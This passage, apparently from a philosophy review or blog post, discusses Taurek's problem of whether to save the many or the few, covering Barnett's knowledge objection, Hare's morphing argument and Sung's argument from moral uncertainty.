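The sceptic can instead agree that we should save the five when we don't know who is where, but say that knowing changes what we should do. Barnett asks how much we have to know. Suppose we learn only that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order. It is hard to believe that this cancels a duty to save the five, and not much easier to believe that learning the person's name or seeing a photograph would.

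In the discussion below the post, a commenter, Daniel, answers that the same difficulty arises for any choice between very different goods. A slightly higher salary should decide between two jobs if we know nothing else about them, but an extra five dollars a week may not decide between a rewarding career in the arts and a lucrative one in business. As we learn more about the jobs, no particular fact marks the point where the extra money stops being decisive. The comparison is fair, but Barnett replies that it leaves Taurek's view with no application to strangers. That would be a large concession, since the people in Taurek's original case were strangers.

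### Turning Al into Bob

Hare (2009) has another argument, in *The ethics of morphing*, that applies even when we know exactly who is in danger. He defends weighing one person's losses against another's gains, which many philosophers accept only within a single life. He does not assume at the outset that different people's survival is equally good. According to the review, he grants, as Taurek could, that you might have no preference between saving Andy in three hours and saving Ben in three hours, and still have none if you could reach Andy half an hour sooner.

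We can apply the argument to Al, Bob and Cait as follows:

1. Anyone could have been very slightly different from how they are.
2. Start with the outcome in which Al survives and the other two die. Now imagine a long series of possible outcomes. At each step the survivor is a little less like Al and a little more like Bob, while the person who dies in Bob's place becomes a little more like Al. Cait lives slightly longer at each step.
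3. Each outcome is better for Cait than the one before and worse for nobody, so a minimally decent person must prefer it.
4. In the last outcome, Bob and Cait survive and Al dies. If preferences must be transitive, a decent person must prefer this outcome to the first.

Chappell noted in a 2011 blog post that Hare's reasoning commits us, contrary to Taurek, to preferring that the many survive.

Step 3 is the weak point, because small differences add up and somewhere in the series the survivor stops being Al. The reviewer compares this to a series that begins with your own baby and ends with a slightly happier stranger. You could reasonably prefer the last outcome that contains your baby to the next one, even though they barely differ. Hare replies that we should ask what you would favour if you didn't know which outcome was actual. The reviewer suspects that a parent could still reasonably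 favour the baby they seem to remember.

A sceptic can also deny that a series of small preferences commits us to preferring the last outcome to the first. Perhaps we are required to prefer one outcome to another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Neighbouring outcomes meet this condition, but the first and last don't, because Al dies in the last. A real rescuer also can't choose the outcomes in between, because they involve saving someone halfway between Al and Bob.

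This reply requires Taurek to give up more than his reply to Kamm did. Against Kamm, he had to deny only that ties are transitive. Here each step is a definite improvement, so he must deny that "better than" is transitive. But many people who count lives would resist Hare's argument too, because it also implies that parents should prefer a happier stranger to have existed in place of their own child.

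### Acting on moral doubt

Sung offers an argument about what Taurek's followers should do if they are less than certain that he is right. The argument, which Muñoz also lists among those that might succeed, is not meant to refute Taurek. The table shows what happens in the drug case on three moral views.

| Action | If either rescue is permissible | If saving the many is a duty | If a coin toss is a duty |
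|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Save the one | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Toss a coin and follow it | Permissible | Wrong, at least if the one wins | Permissible |

Suppose the owner of the drug takes only the first two views seriously. Saving the five is then certainly permissible, while saving the one might be wrong. Even if the owner is 99% sure that Taurek is right, there seems to be no reason to risk saving the one.

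The premise that we should avoid such risks can seem too demanding. Suppose you could save two strangers from a fire by sacrificing your life. You are almost sure that you don't have to, but the sacrifice wouldn't be wrong on any view, so the same reasoning seems to require you to make it. A defender can answer that your interest in staying alive gives you a reason to risk acting wrongly. The owner of the drug has no comparable reason to save the one.

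The last column is harder to set aside. Anyone who thinks there might be a duty to toss a coin has no option they can be sure is permissible. For them, the argument shows only that the owner shouldn't pick the one patient without a toss. It doesn't settle whether to toss a coin or save the five.

We could try to settle this by weighing the risks. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance of a duty to save the five and a 10% chance of a duty to toss a coin. Assume that breaking either duty is equally bad, and that a toss breaks the first duty only if the one patient wins. Tossing then has a 15% chance of being wrong and saving the five outright has a 10% chance, so the owner should save the five. But if denying someone a fair chance is twice as bad as saving too few people, the expected wrong of saving the five doubles and exceeds that of tossing, so the owner should toss the coin. To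 choose between these answers, we would have to compare how serious a mistake is on one moral theory with how serious a different mistake is on another, and philosophers have not agreed on a scale for doing that.
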